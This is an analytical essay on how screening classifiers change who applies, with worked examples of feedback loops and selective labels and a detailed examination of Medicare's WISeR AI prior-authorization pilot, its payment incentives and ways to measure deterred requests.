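When some people decide not to apply, the mix of people in the data changes. Horowitz and colleagues studied classifiers that influence who applies. They constructed an example with two groups of candidates in which a classifier's accuracy on past data could be higher than, lower than or equal to its accuracy on the people who would actually apply. High accuracy on past data therefore doesn't show how well a gatekeeper will judge future applicants.

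Rewording changes what the features mean. At first, a missing document may mean only that a doctor's office was busy. Once most honest offices have learned to send it, its absence becomes a stronger sign that something is wrong. Strategic classification fits into the theory because the changes people make to their files are one kind of distribution map.

Refusing a request hides what would have happened if it had been approved. A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an insurer that refuses to cover a drug never learns how the patient would have done on it. Researchers call such data *selective labels* because earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a survey of 84 works, gives lending as an example of the resulting feedback, in which future training data include only the loans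 that an earlier model led the bank to approve.

Selective labels make harsh mistakes last longer than lenient ones. Suppose a lender lends to any occupation in which it expects at least 70% of borrowers to repay. It makes ten loans in an occupation where the true repayment rate is 80%. There is a 12% chance that six or fewer borrowers repay. If that happens, the lender stops lending to the occupation and collects no more data that could correct its estimate. If it is too optimistic about another occupation, it keeps lending and soon learns of its mistake from the defaults.

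A tax authority learns the correct tax only for the returns it audits. Most of these are suspicious, so it knows little about errors in ordinary-looking returns unless it also audits some at random. In content moderation, someone has to judge whether a post broke the rules, but a post that software deletes may never be reviewed.

Even the outcomes an operator can observe may arrive late. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that a bank can see at once that applicants' files have changed, but may have to wait years to learn whether their risk of default has changed too.

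### One round of retraining

Suppose 900 honest people and 100 cheats send requests to a gatekeeper that sorts their files into three kinds, and the operator later learns which requests were fraudulent. The gatekeeper refuses every file of a kind in which more than 20% of requests are fraudulent. This is the best policy on a given set of requests if letting one cheat through is four times as bad as refusing one honest person.

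| | Complete files | Incomplete files | Inconsistent files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest requests at first | 630 | 180 | 90 |
| Fraudulent requests | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Share fraudulent at first | 5% | 14% | 31% |
| Honest requests after half withdraw | 315 | 90 | 45 |
| Share fraudulent after half withdraw | 9% | 25% | 47% |

The gatekeeper begins by refusing inconsistent files, which gives honest people a 10% chance of refusal and cheats a 40% chance. If half of the honest people won't accept a risk above 8%, that half withdraws, while the cheats all stay because they have more to gain. Fraud rises from 10% to 18% of requests, although there are no more cheats than before. The share of fraud among incomplete files has also passed the 20% threshold for refusal, so the retrained gatekeeper refuses those as well.

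The remaining honest people now face a 30% chance of refusal. If they will accept up to 40%, they stay, and the cycle ends with the gatekeeper approving 315 honest requests. If they will accept only 25%, they leave too. Then every remaining request is fraudulent, and the gatekeeper refuses them all.

Each new filter could beat the previous one on the latest records and still leave the operator with a higher average loss than if it had refused nobody. Suppose each honest person refused counts as a loss of 1 and each cheat let through counts as a loss of 4. On the original 1,000 requests, refusing inconsistent files cuts the average loss from 0.40 to 0.33. After half of the honest people withdraw, the average rises to 0.52. Retraining cuts it to 0.46, which is still above the original 0.40.

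The filter tightens in this example because honest people are more willing to leave than cheats, and because those who leave have the same mix of files as those who stay. If honest people knew which kind of file they had, only the 90 with inconsistent files would withdraw. Incomplete files would still be 14% fraudulent, so the gatekeeper would keep accepting them. It would refuse only fraudulent requests, so its records would show no false refusals, even though 90 honest people had given up.

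The share of requests refused also depends on the gatekeeper's policy. If it always refused the most suspicious 13%, as it does in the first round, that share would not rise when requests became more suspicious overall.

The cycle can also help. If 30 of the cheats give up and the honest people stay, 24% of inconsistent files are still fraudulent, so the filter doesn't change and the pool stays cleaner. But if 60 cheats give up, the figure falls to 15% and the retrained gatekeeper starts accepting inconsistent files again. The cheats may then come back, as in the story about investigations. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar problem in hospitals. A model flags patients who are likely to be readmitted, staff give them extra care, and fewer return. A model retrained on these results may underestimate the risk for patients who don't get the extra care.

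Better evidence from some honest people can hurt others. Suppose nobody withdraws, but half of the 180 honest people with incomplete files add the missing papers. The incomplete files now contain 90 honest requests and 30 fraudulent ones, so 25% are fraudulent, and the retrained gatekeeper refuses all incomplete files. It therefore refuses the 90 honest people who could not find their papers, although their own requests have not changed.

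Competition between gatekeepers can spare people the work of rewording, but it also makes honest people quicker to withdraw from any one gatekeeper, because they have an easy alternative. In a model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, people change their data to please a firm. A monopoly has the most power to make them do so, and two firms offering identical services have none.

Some evidence supports the early part of the cycle. Deshpande and Li's figures on the closing of American Social Security offices imply that the success rate among applicants for disability benefits fell from about 49% to 46%. A model retrained on the later applications would have had a somewhat smaller share of successful cases in its training data. But the closings were not a filter, and the loss of help with the forms may explain part of the drop.

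### Outside changes and slow responses

Data also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the gatekeeper, such as a flu season or a new drug. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, combine the two kinds of change. In their model, the data in period *t* are a mixture:

D*ₜ*(θ) = (1 − α*ₜ*)D(θ) + α*ₜP*ₜ.

*Pₜ* is the part of the data that doesn't respond to the model, and α*ₜ* is its share. If α*ₜ* is 0, the setup reduces to the original theory, and if α*ₜ* is 1, all change comes from causes other than the model.

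The outside part makes retraining less likely to overreact. The condition on sensitivity becomes

ε < γ/[(1 − α)β],

where α is the smallest outside share in any period. If at least half of the data never respond to the model, the gatekeeper can tolerate twice as strong a response from the rest. But the stable model now moves as the outside world changes, so retraining has to chase it. Lee and Zrnic's bound on the extra loss from retraining grows with the total distance that the stable model moves. Retraining on the latest data therefore works well when outside change is slow and can work badly when it is fast and erratic.

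An operator may find it hard to tell the two kinds of change apart. In the example above, fraud rose from 10% to 18% of requests because 450 honest people withdrew. It would also have risen to 18% if nobody had withdrawn and another 100 cheats had arrived. Tightening the filter might be sensible in the second case, but in the first the filter itself caused the rise. The number of requests helps to distinguish the cases, since it falls to 550 in the first and rises to 1,100 in the second, but it is less useful if demand is changing for other reasons too. Fybish and Susnjak describe a method for detecting whether a model caused a change in its data, but it requires the operator to misclassify some cases on purpose, which an insurer could hardly do to patients who need treatment.

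People may also respond slowly. The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the current model, not on earlier ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which only part of the population adjusts in each period. If a fifth of those who have not yet adjusted do so each month, an operator who checks after one month sees 20% of the eventual effect, and after three months about half. Memory can also matter after a rule ends. It may explain why Israeli doctors kept prescribing less cefuroxime once they no longer needed approval.

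### How much anyone has measured

Most work in this field is theoretical. The usual experiment takes a real but fixed dataset and adds an invented rule for how people respond. Perdomo and colleagues, for example, used real credit records but simulated applicants who altered features such as their number of open credit lines. Such experiments can test whether a retraining method works if people respond as assumed, but they can't show how people actually respond.

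Kehrenberg and colleagues knew of no work that had built a distribution map by deploying a series of real models and recording the data that followed each one. Doing so would be slow and expensive, and could be unethical, since some people would have to live with the worse models. It would also give D(θ) only for the models tried. Fybish and Susnjak call for more real-world studies, because the evidence that many proposed solutions work comes only from theoretical models or synthetic data.

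Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant with an irregular income a low score, and so a high interest rate. If many of them default, the lender can't tell from its ordinary records whether the income or the rate caused the defaults, because the two always occur together. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that data from one such fixed model can't, in general, separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the features behind it.

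They also identify situations in which the two can be separated. One is when the predictions include some randomness, so that similar people receive different scores. Another is when the model's output jumps between a few values while the people it describes differ only gradually. The Facebook study of deleted comments similarly compared comments just above and just below a threshold. In every case, the operator must have stored the predictions along with the features and outcomes.

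Some studies of this kind use data from deployed systems. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a test on Wisconsin's early warning system, which identifies pupils at risk of dropping out of high school. If the system works, pupils predicted to be at high risk should get help that makes them less likely to drop out than their records alone would suggest. Such tests are easier because a prediction can change whether a pupil graduates, but not the past grades it was based on.

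Gatekeepers are harder to study this way because withdrawn requests leave no record, whereas Wisconsin's schools have a record of every pupil, whatever the model predicts. The earlier studies of drug restrictions and deleted comments measured how people responded to a rule or a decision, which is one part of a distribution map. They didn't follow a model that learned from those responses and then screened people again, so they can't show how often the tightening cycle occurs.

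## How to judge whether a gatekeeper serves its stated purpose

If a gatekeeper's stated purpose is to stop waste and allow needed care, it should keep ineligible people from getting the care without causing eligible people to miss care they would otherwise have had. This test includes people who would have asked for care but decided not to because of the gatekeeper. Operators usually judge a gatekeeper by its rulings, such as how many requests it refuses and how often it is right, and these measures leave out people who never make a request.

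Among eligible people, the share who get approval is

(1 − share who withdraw) × (1 − share of requests refused).

An auditor can estimate the share refused by rechecking a sample of requests. The operator's files hold nothing about the share who withdraw.

### One filter in two worlds

Suppose 1,000 people with eligible requests and 100 with ineligible ones would apply if there were no gatekeeper. The operator installs a filter that refuses 5% of the eligible requests it receives and 80% of the ineligible ones. In world A, the forms are long and confusing, so 300 people with eligible requests and 60 with ineligible ones withdraw. In world B, only the 60 people with ineligible requests withdraw.

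| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible requests received | 700 | 1,000 |
| Ineligible requests received | 40 | 40 |
| False refusals | 35 | 50 |
| Correct refusals | 32 | 32 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 48% | 39% |
| Eligible people left without approval | 335 | 50 |

In world A, 335 eligible people go without approval, nearly seven times as many as in B. Yet a check of every refusal would make the gatekeeper look better in A, because it makes fewer false refusals there and a larger share of its refusals are correct. It judges requests equally well in both worlds, but fewer eligible people make requests in A, so it has fewer of them to refuse by mistake.

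In both worlds, the gatekeeper stops 92 of the 100 ineligible requests. People withdrew 60 of those, so most of the waste the gatekeeper prevents is also missing from the records.

### What the usual measures miss

The refusal rate is 9.1% in A (67 of 740 requests) and 7.9% in B (82 of 1,040), so the better gatekeeper, B, has a slightly lower rate, but only by luck. If another 30 ineligible people withdrew in A, the filter would refuse 43 of 710 requests, or 6.1%. A would then have the lower rate while still leaving 335 eligible people without approval.

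Accuracy, the share of all rulings that are right, is about 94% in both worlds. Approving every request received would be slightly more accurate, at 94.6% in A and 96.2% in B, because so few ineligible people apply. But so few apply because of the filter, and if the operator removed it on this evidence, the 60 who had stayed away could come back.

A also looks better when judged by appeals. If everyone appealed and the appeals body never made a mistake, it would reverse 52% of refusals in A and 61% in B. In practice most people don't appeal. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) links to an article on Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. According to the article's headline, these plans refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, only one in ten refusals was appealed, and four in five appeals succeeded. If every wrong refusal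 was appealed, only about 8% of all refusals were wrong. If refusals that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, the figure is 80%. Even a successful appeal doesn't prove that the reviewer made a mistake, since the doctor may have added a missing document.

A final approval rate also counts a request as a success if it was first refused and later approved, so it can hide both the refusal and the wait. The Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement* describes the case of Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old former mailman in Washington state who needed an injection for back pain so severe that he couldn't drive. A contractor in the WISeR pilot refused the request on 4 March and approved it on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the application.

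Money saved is the most misleading of these measures. If each treatment costs $1,000, the gatekeeper saves $427,000 in A and $142,000 in B. It saves $285,000 more in A because 285 eligible people who get care in B don't get it in A.

Spending can also fall for reasons unrelated to review. KFF found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the services in WISeR, and that spending on them grew largely because prices rose. Medicare changed how it pays for skin substitutes nationwide at about the time the pilot began, so crediting WISeR with the whole fall in spending on them would overstate the effect of prior authorization.

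### How Medicare pays its AI reviewers

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays each WISeR contractor a share of the spending that the contractor averts. The calculation uses "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to CMS's *WISeR Provider Fact Sheet*. PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* quotes the agency's instructions to applicants, which define these as refusals not followed by an approved resubmission or a successful appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group quoted by Courthouse News, puts the contractor's share at up to 20%.

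A contractor therefore earns nothing from a patient whose doctor never asks. If it were paid 20% of $1,000 for each refusal, and everyone accepted the refusals, it would earn $13,400 in world A and $16,400 in world B. This formula gives a contractor no reason to scare doctors away from applying, but it does reward refusals that nobody contests, including false ones.

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* makes a substantial case for the design. The pilot covers services that have published coverage criteria and that can hurt patients when doctors misuse them, for example through bleeding or infection. It leaves out emergency care and care that would be dangerous to delay. Contractors must apply the existing criteria, and a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal. Doctors who request prior approval find out before treatment whether Medicare will pay.

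The payment rules also discourage careless refusals. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician, and the contractor pays for each review. The contractor receives only one payment per patient, however often it refuses, and must return the money if an appeal succeeds. CMS audits a contractor's rulings, lowers its pay if they are inaccurate and can expel it from the pilot if it is often wrong.

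How well this works depends partly on the size of the penalties. EFF reports that, according to a CMS guide, low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%. Suppose a contractor correctly refuses 100 requests and earns $200 for each, or $20,000. If it also wrongly refuses 20 requests and nobody contests them, it earns $24,000. A 10% penalty reduces that to $21,600, which is still more than it would have earned from the correct refusals alone. But if half of the 20 doctors resubmit successfully, it earns $19,800 after the penalty, minus the cost of the extra reviews. These sums leave out a discount listed in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* and the risk of expulsion, which could matter more to a contractor than any of these amounts.

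The safeguard against false refusals therefore depends on doctors resubmitting refused requests. If a doctor has no staff to do this, or the patient gives up, the contractor keeps its payment. Appealing is even harder, because doctors can't appeal a refused request directly. They must first warn the patient that Medicare may not pay, provide the treatment, submit the claim and wait for Medicare to deny it. Few appeals might mean that the refusals were right, or that few doctors will treat patients on those terms.

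GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined the design in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) and concluded that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. One reason was that WISeR moves decisions from Medicare's regional contractors, whose review costs CMS covers, to companies that earn more when Medicare pays fewer claims. The regional contractors still process the claims but must follow the companies' rulings. GAO thought the change could affect outcomes even though the coverage criteria stay the same.

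The health department, which includes CMS, replied that the notice was only guidance, that participation was voluntary and that no coverage or payment requirement had changed. GAO answered that joining may be voluntary for the companies but mostly isn't for doctors, who face a review whether or not they request one in advance. Previously, fewer than 1% of Medicare claims received any manual review.

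The American Medical Association warned CMS that paying companies based on how much care they refuse creates "a clear risk" that patients will lose necessary care. GAO cited this concern, but it was deciding a legal question about possible effects and noted that the actual effects were still unclear. Its finding is good evidence that the incentives have changed, but it doesn't establish how many refusals were wrong.

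### What the WISeR records show

EFF sued CMS for records in March 2026 and has since published two large batches. These records and press reports give some idea of how often contractors refuse requests, but the figures are hard to interpret.

Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a Washington Post report on Texas, where about 62% of requests were approved initially and physician review raised the total to 84%. Physicians approved about 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first, which could show that human review is an effective safeguard or that the initial review stops far too many good requests. Both Texas rates are lower than those in Medicare Advantage, which often exceed 90%, and the 92% average that National Law Review gives for prior authorization in traditional Medicare. CMS chose the WISeR services because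 it thought doctors overused them, so lower approval rates would be expected if CMS was right.

In Washington state, Virtix Health refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, according to EFF. These figures may overstate how many patients it turned away, because a doctor who resubmits a request can receive several refusals for one patient.

Sources disagree on the number of refusals. Terzo reports that the first batch of records shows 5,944 refusals by two contractors in three months, while EFF describes the same batch as showing over 20,000 refusals by two contractors. Both can't be right if they cover the same contractors and months. Neither total shows how many of the refusals were false.

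Ohio shows why a low refusal rate can be just as hard to interpret. About a month before the launch, Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. A contractor that did this would wrongly refuse no requests, but it would also stop no waste. Yet Ohio providers complained in March about long waits, including one who had waited over a month and a half for the tracking number that goes with a decision.

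Delay is much better documented than error. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March:

| Contractor | State | What CMS complained of |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Zyter | Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
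| Innovaccer | Ohio | Online portal still closed after a month's extension |
| Virtix Health | Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions" |

The contractors largely blamed a rushed start. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes of its backlog. Zyter said it had joined about a month after the others, that its problems were technical and did not affect clinical decisions, and that it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. The published records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer. Innovaccer had warned CMS in advance, but CMS chose not to postpone the launch.

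Critics can point to delays for patients. In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals for Senator Cantwell's report. Procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight, and hospitals had added staff to handle requests. The University of Washington's medical system waited an average of 15 to 20 days for a response and had almost 100 patients waiting for injections. Hospitals lose income when Medicare refuses to pay, and Cantwell opposes the pilot, so both have reason to stress the failures. But CMS's own letters describe similar delays, so the survey is more credible about delays than about its complaint that refusals were clinically unjustified.

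Both sides can cite the same letters. Hanson points out that the letters show regulators setting deadlines and demanding repairs, but don't establish that patients lost care they needed. CMS later ordered Virtix to submit a plan to correct its missed deadlines. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) notes that this finding concerned speed, not the accuracy of the company's AI.

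The pilot is still in place after the Senate voted 46 to 50 in July against taking up a resolution to overturn it. To judge the pilot's rulings, one would want CMS's audit results on how many refusals and approvals met the coverage criteria, though even perfect results would cover only the requests doctors made.

### Can a withdrawal count as a saving?

Medicare spends less whenever a patient goes without treatment, so a withdrawal counts as a saving in its accounts. Shi found that withdrawals made up most of the savings from Medicare's hospital audits. Leaving withdrawals out would greatly understate a gatekeeper's effect on spending.

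A request that nobody makes does not necessarily serve the gatekeeper's purpose. *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (Federal Register, 2025) gives the legal basis for WISeR as a power to test ways of reducing spending "while preserving or enhancing the quality of care". An unmade request saves the same amount whether or not it was eligible. If it was ineligible and the treatment was useless, care does not suffer, but if it was eligible, the patient may have needed the treatment.

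In world A, comparing spending with and without the gatekeeper would show savings of $427,000. The contractor's pay would be based on $67,000 of that, the cost of the requests it refused. Only the $92,000 saved on ineligible requests clearly serves the purpose. The pay calculation therefore leaves out most of the waste the gatekeeper prevented and includes $35,000 from false refusals.

Under WISeR's pay formula, the contractor gets paid when a doctor asks for approval once, is refused and gives up, but not when a doctor reads about the new requirement and never asks. The patients in the two cases may be equally eligible, so anyone evaluating the pilot would need to follow both.

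Some patients give up partway through the approval process. For years, Bill Curry, a 65-year-old rancher in Oklahoma, drove two and a half hours each way every quarter to get an injection for back pain. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that on a trip in February he learned he now needed approval, so he had to return about a month later for the injection. The clinic then asked him to come back a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone. If the clinic needs that form for his next request and never submits the request, Medicare will save the price of an injection that nobody refused.

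A doctor's decision to withdraw can affect many patients. Parker Poe reports a concern that the burden could lead physicians to stop offering some of the treatments. Their patients may then never hear that those treatments exist, so even a careful search for abandoned requests would miss these cases.

### Ways to find the missing requests

Several methods can estimate how many people would have asked. They differ in what they cost and in which people they still miss.

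The most reliable method is to introduce the gatekeeper in randomly chosen places. If 100 of 200 similar areas get it, the difference in treatment between the two groups measures the gatekeeper's whole effect, including withdrawals. An operator that intends to cover everyone can instead stagger the start and compare early areas with late ones, as Deshpande and Li did with the Social Security office closings. Some areas go without whatever good the gatekeeper does, though, and the operator has to wait for its savings. A staggered start also can't measure long-term effects, because the comparison ends when the last area joins.

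CMS chose the WISeR states partly for "comparison feasibility", not at random, and EFF's list of released records includes contracts for an evaluation. With only six states, a local event such as the closing of a large pain clinic could distort the result. Randomly choosing medical practices within a state would give many more units to compare, but doctors in nearby practices talk to one another, so those not chosen may change their habits too.

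Comparing a pilot state with its neighbour can also mislead. WISeR's rules depend on where the treatment takes place, so a patient can avoid them by crossing into a state outside the pilot. Suppose 100 patients on each side of a border would normally get an injection, and 10 from the pilot side cross over to get theirs. The pilot state then records 90 injections, 18% fewer than its neighbour's 110, although all 200 patients got one.

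Comparing the reviewed services with similar services that need no approval is much cheaper, because it uses existing records. Neprash and Barnett could do this in their study of the pilot, using services that Medicare had planned to include and then left out. The method fails if the gatekeeper also affects the unreviewed service. Suppose each service normally has 100 patients. Review cuts one to 80, and 10 of the missing patients switch to the other, which rises to 110. The reviewed service now has 27% fewer patients than the other, although review reduced its numbers by only 20%. If paperwork takes up so much staff time that doctors do less of everything, the comparison understates the fall.

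Neither of these comparisons shows whether the missing patients were eligible. To find out, an auditor has to sample at random from everyone who might have applied, which here means the records of patients with spinal pain. That sample can include patients who met the criteria for an injection but for whom nobody requested one. A sample of requests alone would miss them, though it would still let the auditor estimate how many rulings were wrong.

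Some of these patients would have gone without an injection anyway, because they were afraid of needles or felt better. So the auditor needs the same figure from places without the gatekeeper. If nobody requests an injection for 30% of eligible patients in a pilot state and for 10% elsewhere, the gatekeeper probably accounts for the 20-point difference. Clinicians would need 500 hours to read 500 files from each place, at half an hour per file. They would still miss patients who never saw a doctor, and they might misjudge those whose doctors kept thin notes. Doctors in the pilot states also have more reason to document symptoms fully, so the same patient could look eligible there and ineligible elsewhere.

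Tax authorities have used random audits to study people they would not normally check. Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*, used such audits to see how much Americans misreported as the IRS cut its ordinary audits from 1% of individual returns in 2008 to 0.5% in 2014, with deeper cuts for some kinds of taxpayer than for others. They estimate that each dollar spent on audits brings in about $3 directly and another $5 to $20 from people who comply more because audits are more common. By these estimates, counting only what auditors collect would leave out 63% to 87% of the revenue that audits bring in.

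This approach can capture responses across the whole population, but only if researchers account for everything else that affects how people report. Plumley and colleagues contrast it with studies of small networks, such as the clients of one tax preparer, which allow cleaner comparisons but may not apply elsewhere. Extra revenue is also an ambiguous sign of success. If one taxpayer hides $100 of tax and a nervous one overpays by $40 because she has given up a valid deduction, their combined returns are only $60 short. The government collects $40 more than if she had claimed the deduction, but the evader still hides $100. To detect this, auditors would have to report overpayments separately from underpayments.

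An operator can also waive the review for a random group, for example by telling a randomly chosen half of all practices that it will approve everything they request for the next six months. Suppose each half would send 1,000 eligible and 100 ineligible requests without the review. With the gatekeeper from world A, the exempt practices will send all 1,100 and the others will send 740. An audit of both sets would then show that the reviewed practices held back 300 eligible requests and 60 ineligible ones.

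The operator has to announce the waiver in advance, because people who have already decided not to ask won't come back unless they know about it. A secret waiver would still help with selective labels, since it shows what happens to people the gatekeeper would have refused. With an announced waiver, the operator must pay for ineligible requests, and some doctors may rush through as many procedures as they can before the six months end, which would make normal withdrawal look larger than it is.

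WISeR plans to exempt some doctors from review based on their record. These doctors probably differed from others to begin with, so comparing the two groups won't isolate the effect of review the way a random waiver would. Exempt doctors may also stay cautious because, according to National Law Review, they are evaluated again every quarter and can lose the exemption.

Ohio may have accidentally had something close to a secret waiver. If Innovaccer automatically approved every request for some weeks, refusals can't explain any fall in treatment there during those weeks. The remaining possible explanations would be withdrawal, delay and outside causes. A researcher would need to know exactly when the automatic approvals ended and whether doctors had heard about them.

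Surveying people who didn't apply is the only one of these methods that can directly show why they stayed away. It costs less than withholding a programme from half the country, but the right people are hard to find. They don't appear on lists of applicants, so the researcher has to start from a wider list, such as patients with a diagnosis or households with low incomes. Answers may also be unreliable. Doctors who dislike prior authorization may blame it for decisions they would have made anyway, and patients can't report a treatment that their doctor never mentioned. Interviewing doctors and patients about the same cases would catch some of these errors.

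### When deterrence is the purpose

A defender of gatekeepers could object that this argument treats deterrence as a side effect when it is the purpose. CMS argues that some providers abuse Medicare by supplying expensive skin substitutes or nerve stimulators to patients who may not benefit. If such a provider stops requesting approval because it expects a refusal, the gatekeeper has served its purpose without anyone spending money on a review.

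A fair test gives the gatekeeper credit for the 60 ineligible people who withdraw in each world, but that credit doesn't excuse the loss of the 300 eligible people in world A. CMS states that WISeR doesn't change what Medicare covers or what it pays. A patient who met the criteria before the pilot still meets them now, so if paperwork keeps that patient from treatment, the pilot has failed by CMS's own standard. If CMS thinks the criteria are too generous, it can narrow them openly, and patients and doctors can argue about the change.

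The defender can reply that eligible care isn't always worthwhile. A burden might then help by discouraging the least useful requests, as Nichols and Zeckhauser argue ordeals can. This can reverse the ranking of the two worlds. Suppose again that each treatment costs $1,000, and that ineligible treatments are worth nothing to the patient.

| Average value of an eligible treatment | Net benefit of the gatekeeper in A | In B |
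|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | −$75,500 | +$67,000 |
| $600 | +$226,000 | +$112,000 |

The gatekeeper in A does more harm than good when eligible treatment is worth more than it costs. If that treatment is worth less than it costs, A is better because it prevents more treatments that cost more than they are worth. These calculations exclude the time everyone spends on forms and the pain of waiting.

So the defender may be right, but has to show that the care patients went without was of little value. Whether the restrictions in Medicare's drug plans were worthwhile depended on the same thing, and we can't judge that from a fall in requests alone.

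Sometimes a gatekeeper's stated purpose is too vague for any evidence to show whether the gatekeeper serves it. Hanson quotes CMS's description of the WISeR services as ones that "may be fraudulent, and wasteful, or of low-value". Fraud concerns honesty and low value concerns whether care is worthwhile, but the contractors rule on eligibility. Suppose the pilot had prevented 1,000 injections, all of them honest, eligible and slightly helpful, but not worth their price. That would be a failure if WISeR exists to enforce the coverage criteria, but a success if it exists to reduce low-value care.

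The legal aim of "preserving or enhancing the quality of care" is similarly unclear. It could refer to the average quality of care, or it could require that no group of patients end up worse off. If 50 patients avoid a useless injection and its risks, but 5 others lose one that would have let them walk, the average may have risen even though those 5 are worse off. Researchers can count the patients in each group, but someone with authority over the programme has to say how to weigh the gains against the losses.

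A tax authority is easier to judge than a platform that says it wants "healthy conversation", because its purpose is clearer. It is meant to collect the correct tax, so it falls short whenever a taxpayer is too nervous to claim a valid deduction, even though it collects more money. Facebook's deletions led to the loss of dozens of permitted comments for each one that broke the rules, and whether that made conversation healthier depends on what "healthy" means.

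Secret criteria would make the problem worse. EFF found a CMS planning document from June 2025 that lists services the pilot might add in later years, including medications with no publicly available coverage criteria. Outside researchers could count the patients who stopped getting such a drug, but without the criteria they couldn't tell which of those patients had been eligible.

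## Ways to deter fewer honest people

An operator can keep more honest people from withdrawing by reducing any of three terms in the formula for deciding whether to apply: the burden of making a request, the applicant's estimate of the chance of a false refusal, and the further loss that a refusal brings. Most remedies also make things easier for cheats, and researchers have tested only a few in experiments.

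### Less work for each request

The best experimental evidence concerns making it easier to apply. In Finkelstein and Notowidigdo's study of American food benefits, giving people information and help with the forms tripled enrolment, although such help takes staff time and brought in somewhat less needy people.

Insurers can also exempt patients who already take a drug from new approval requirements. AcademyHealth describes a study by Kyle and Keating of Medicare patients who were stable on cancer drugs when their plans began to require approval. Their next refill came about 10 days late on average, and their odds of stopping the drug within four months rose sevenfold compared with similar patients whose plans added no requirement. An exemption would prevent this, though some patients would keep getting a drug that no longer helps them.

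Removing a requirement doesn't reliably bring requests back. Some state Medicaid programmes stopped requiring approval for buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction. Prescriptions rose in one study, but a larger analysis of 23 states found no substantial overall change.

Software can make it quicker to try again after a refusal. In Washington state, the WISeR contractor's portal now copies the details of a refused request into the new form, according to Virtix Health's *July WISeR Updates* (2026). CMS also suggests that contractors could nudge doctors towards better-supported care while they are still filling in the form. Such a prompt could spare a doctor a hopeless request or discourage a good one. A doctor who then closes the form submits no request, so the contractor would have to keep unfinished forms to learn which had happened.

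### Gold cards

A *gold card* exempts a doctor from review once an insurer has approved nearly all of that doctor's recent requests. The doctor no longer has to do the paperwork or worry about a refusal, and reviewers can spend their time on other requests. At least 10 American states require insurers to offer gold cards. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Centene joins insurers waiving prior authorizations for top providers* that the insurer Centene has adopted them too.

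Under the law Texas passed in 2021, a doctor could earn an exemption, or gold card, for a service by making at least five requests for it in six months and having at least 90% of them approved. Only 3% of providers qualified, according to testimony from the state's insurance department that The Hospitalist reported in 2025. This was partly because doctors had to earn each exemption separately, so a gold card for brain scans with one insurer didn't cover other services or other insurers. The law also applies to only about a fifth of the state's insurance market.

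Doctors who made few requests found it harder to qualify for an exemption. Suppose each of a doctor's requests has a 95% chance of approval. If she makes five, all five must be approved to reach 90%, and the chance of that is 77%. If she makes ten, she can have one refused and still qualify, so her chance rises to 91%. In September 2025 Texas lengthened the period to a year, which gives doctors time to make more requests. Insurers must now also report each year how many exemptions they grant.

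The minimum number of requests excludes the doctors whom review deters most. A doctor who has 12 eligible patients but requests approval for only 4 because of the paperwork can't earn the exemption, even if all 4 requests are approved. Ravi Gupta, who studies prior authorization at Johns Hopkins University, told The Hospitalist that large practices have more staff to help with the process. Gold cards may therefore go mostly to doctors who were unlikely to withdraw anyway.

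A gold card also doesn't help doctors who don't know they have one. A Texas bill analysis, reproduced by LegiPlex (2025), says that the notices come by post and that doctors who work at several offices easily miss them. In the Texas Medical Association's *Shielding the Gold Card Law*, one doctor complained that no insurer had contacted his practice about its status.

WISeR's gold cards are easier to earn. A doctor needs at least 10 requests, but they can be spread across all the services in the pilot. One exemption covers them all. Contractors can set the required approval rate at 90% or lower. The exemption lasts at least a year, so the quarterly evaluations mainly determine who becomes exempt.

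Virtix Health's *Introducing the WISeR Gold Carding Program* (2026) sets the approval rate needed for exemption in Washington at 80% for the first year, and counts a refused request as approved if the doctor resubmits it successfully. Virtix exempted 13 clinicians from 6 July and another 53 from 1 October, and plans to raise the threshold to 90% in January 2027. In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health planned to start exempting doctors on 6 July with a 90% threshold, according to West's *WISeR to Roll Out Gold-Card Program for Texas Physicians July 6*. Ohio's contractor expected to start only in early 2027, according to the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026). That contractor was approving about 80% of cases in August, so a doctor with an average record there would miss a 90% threshold.

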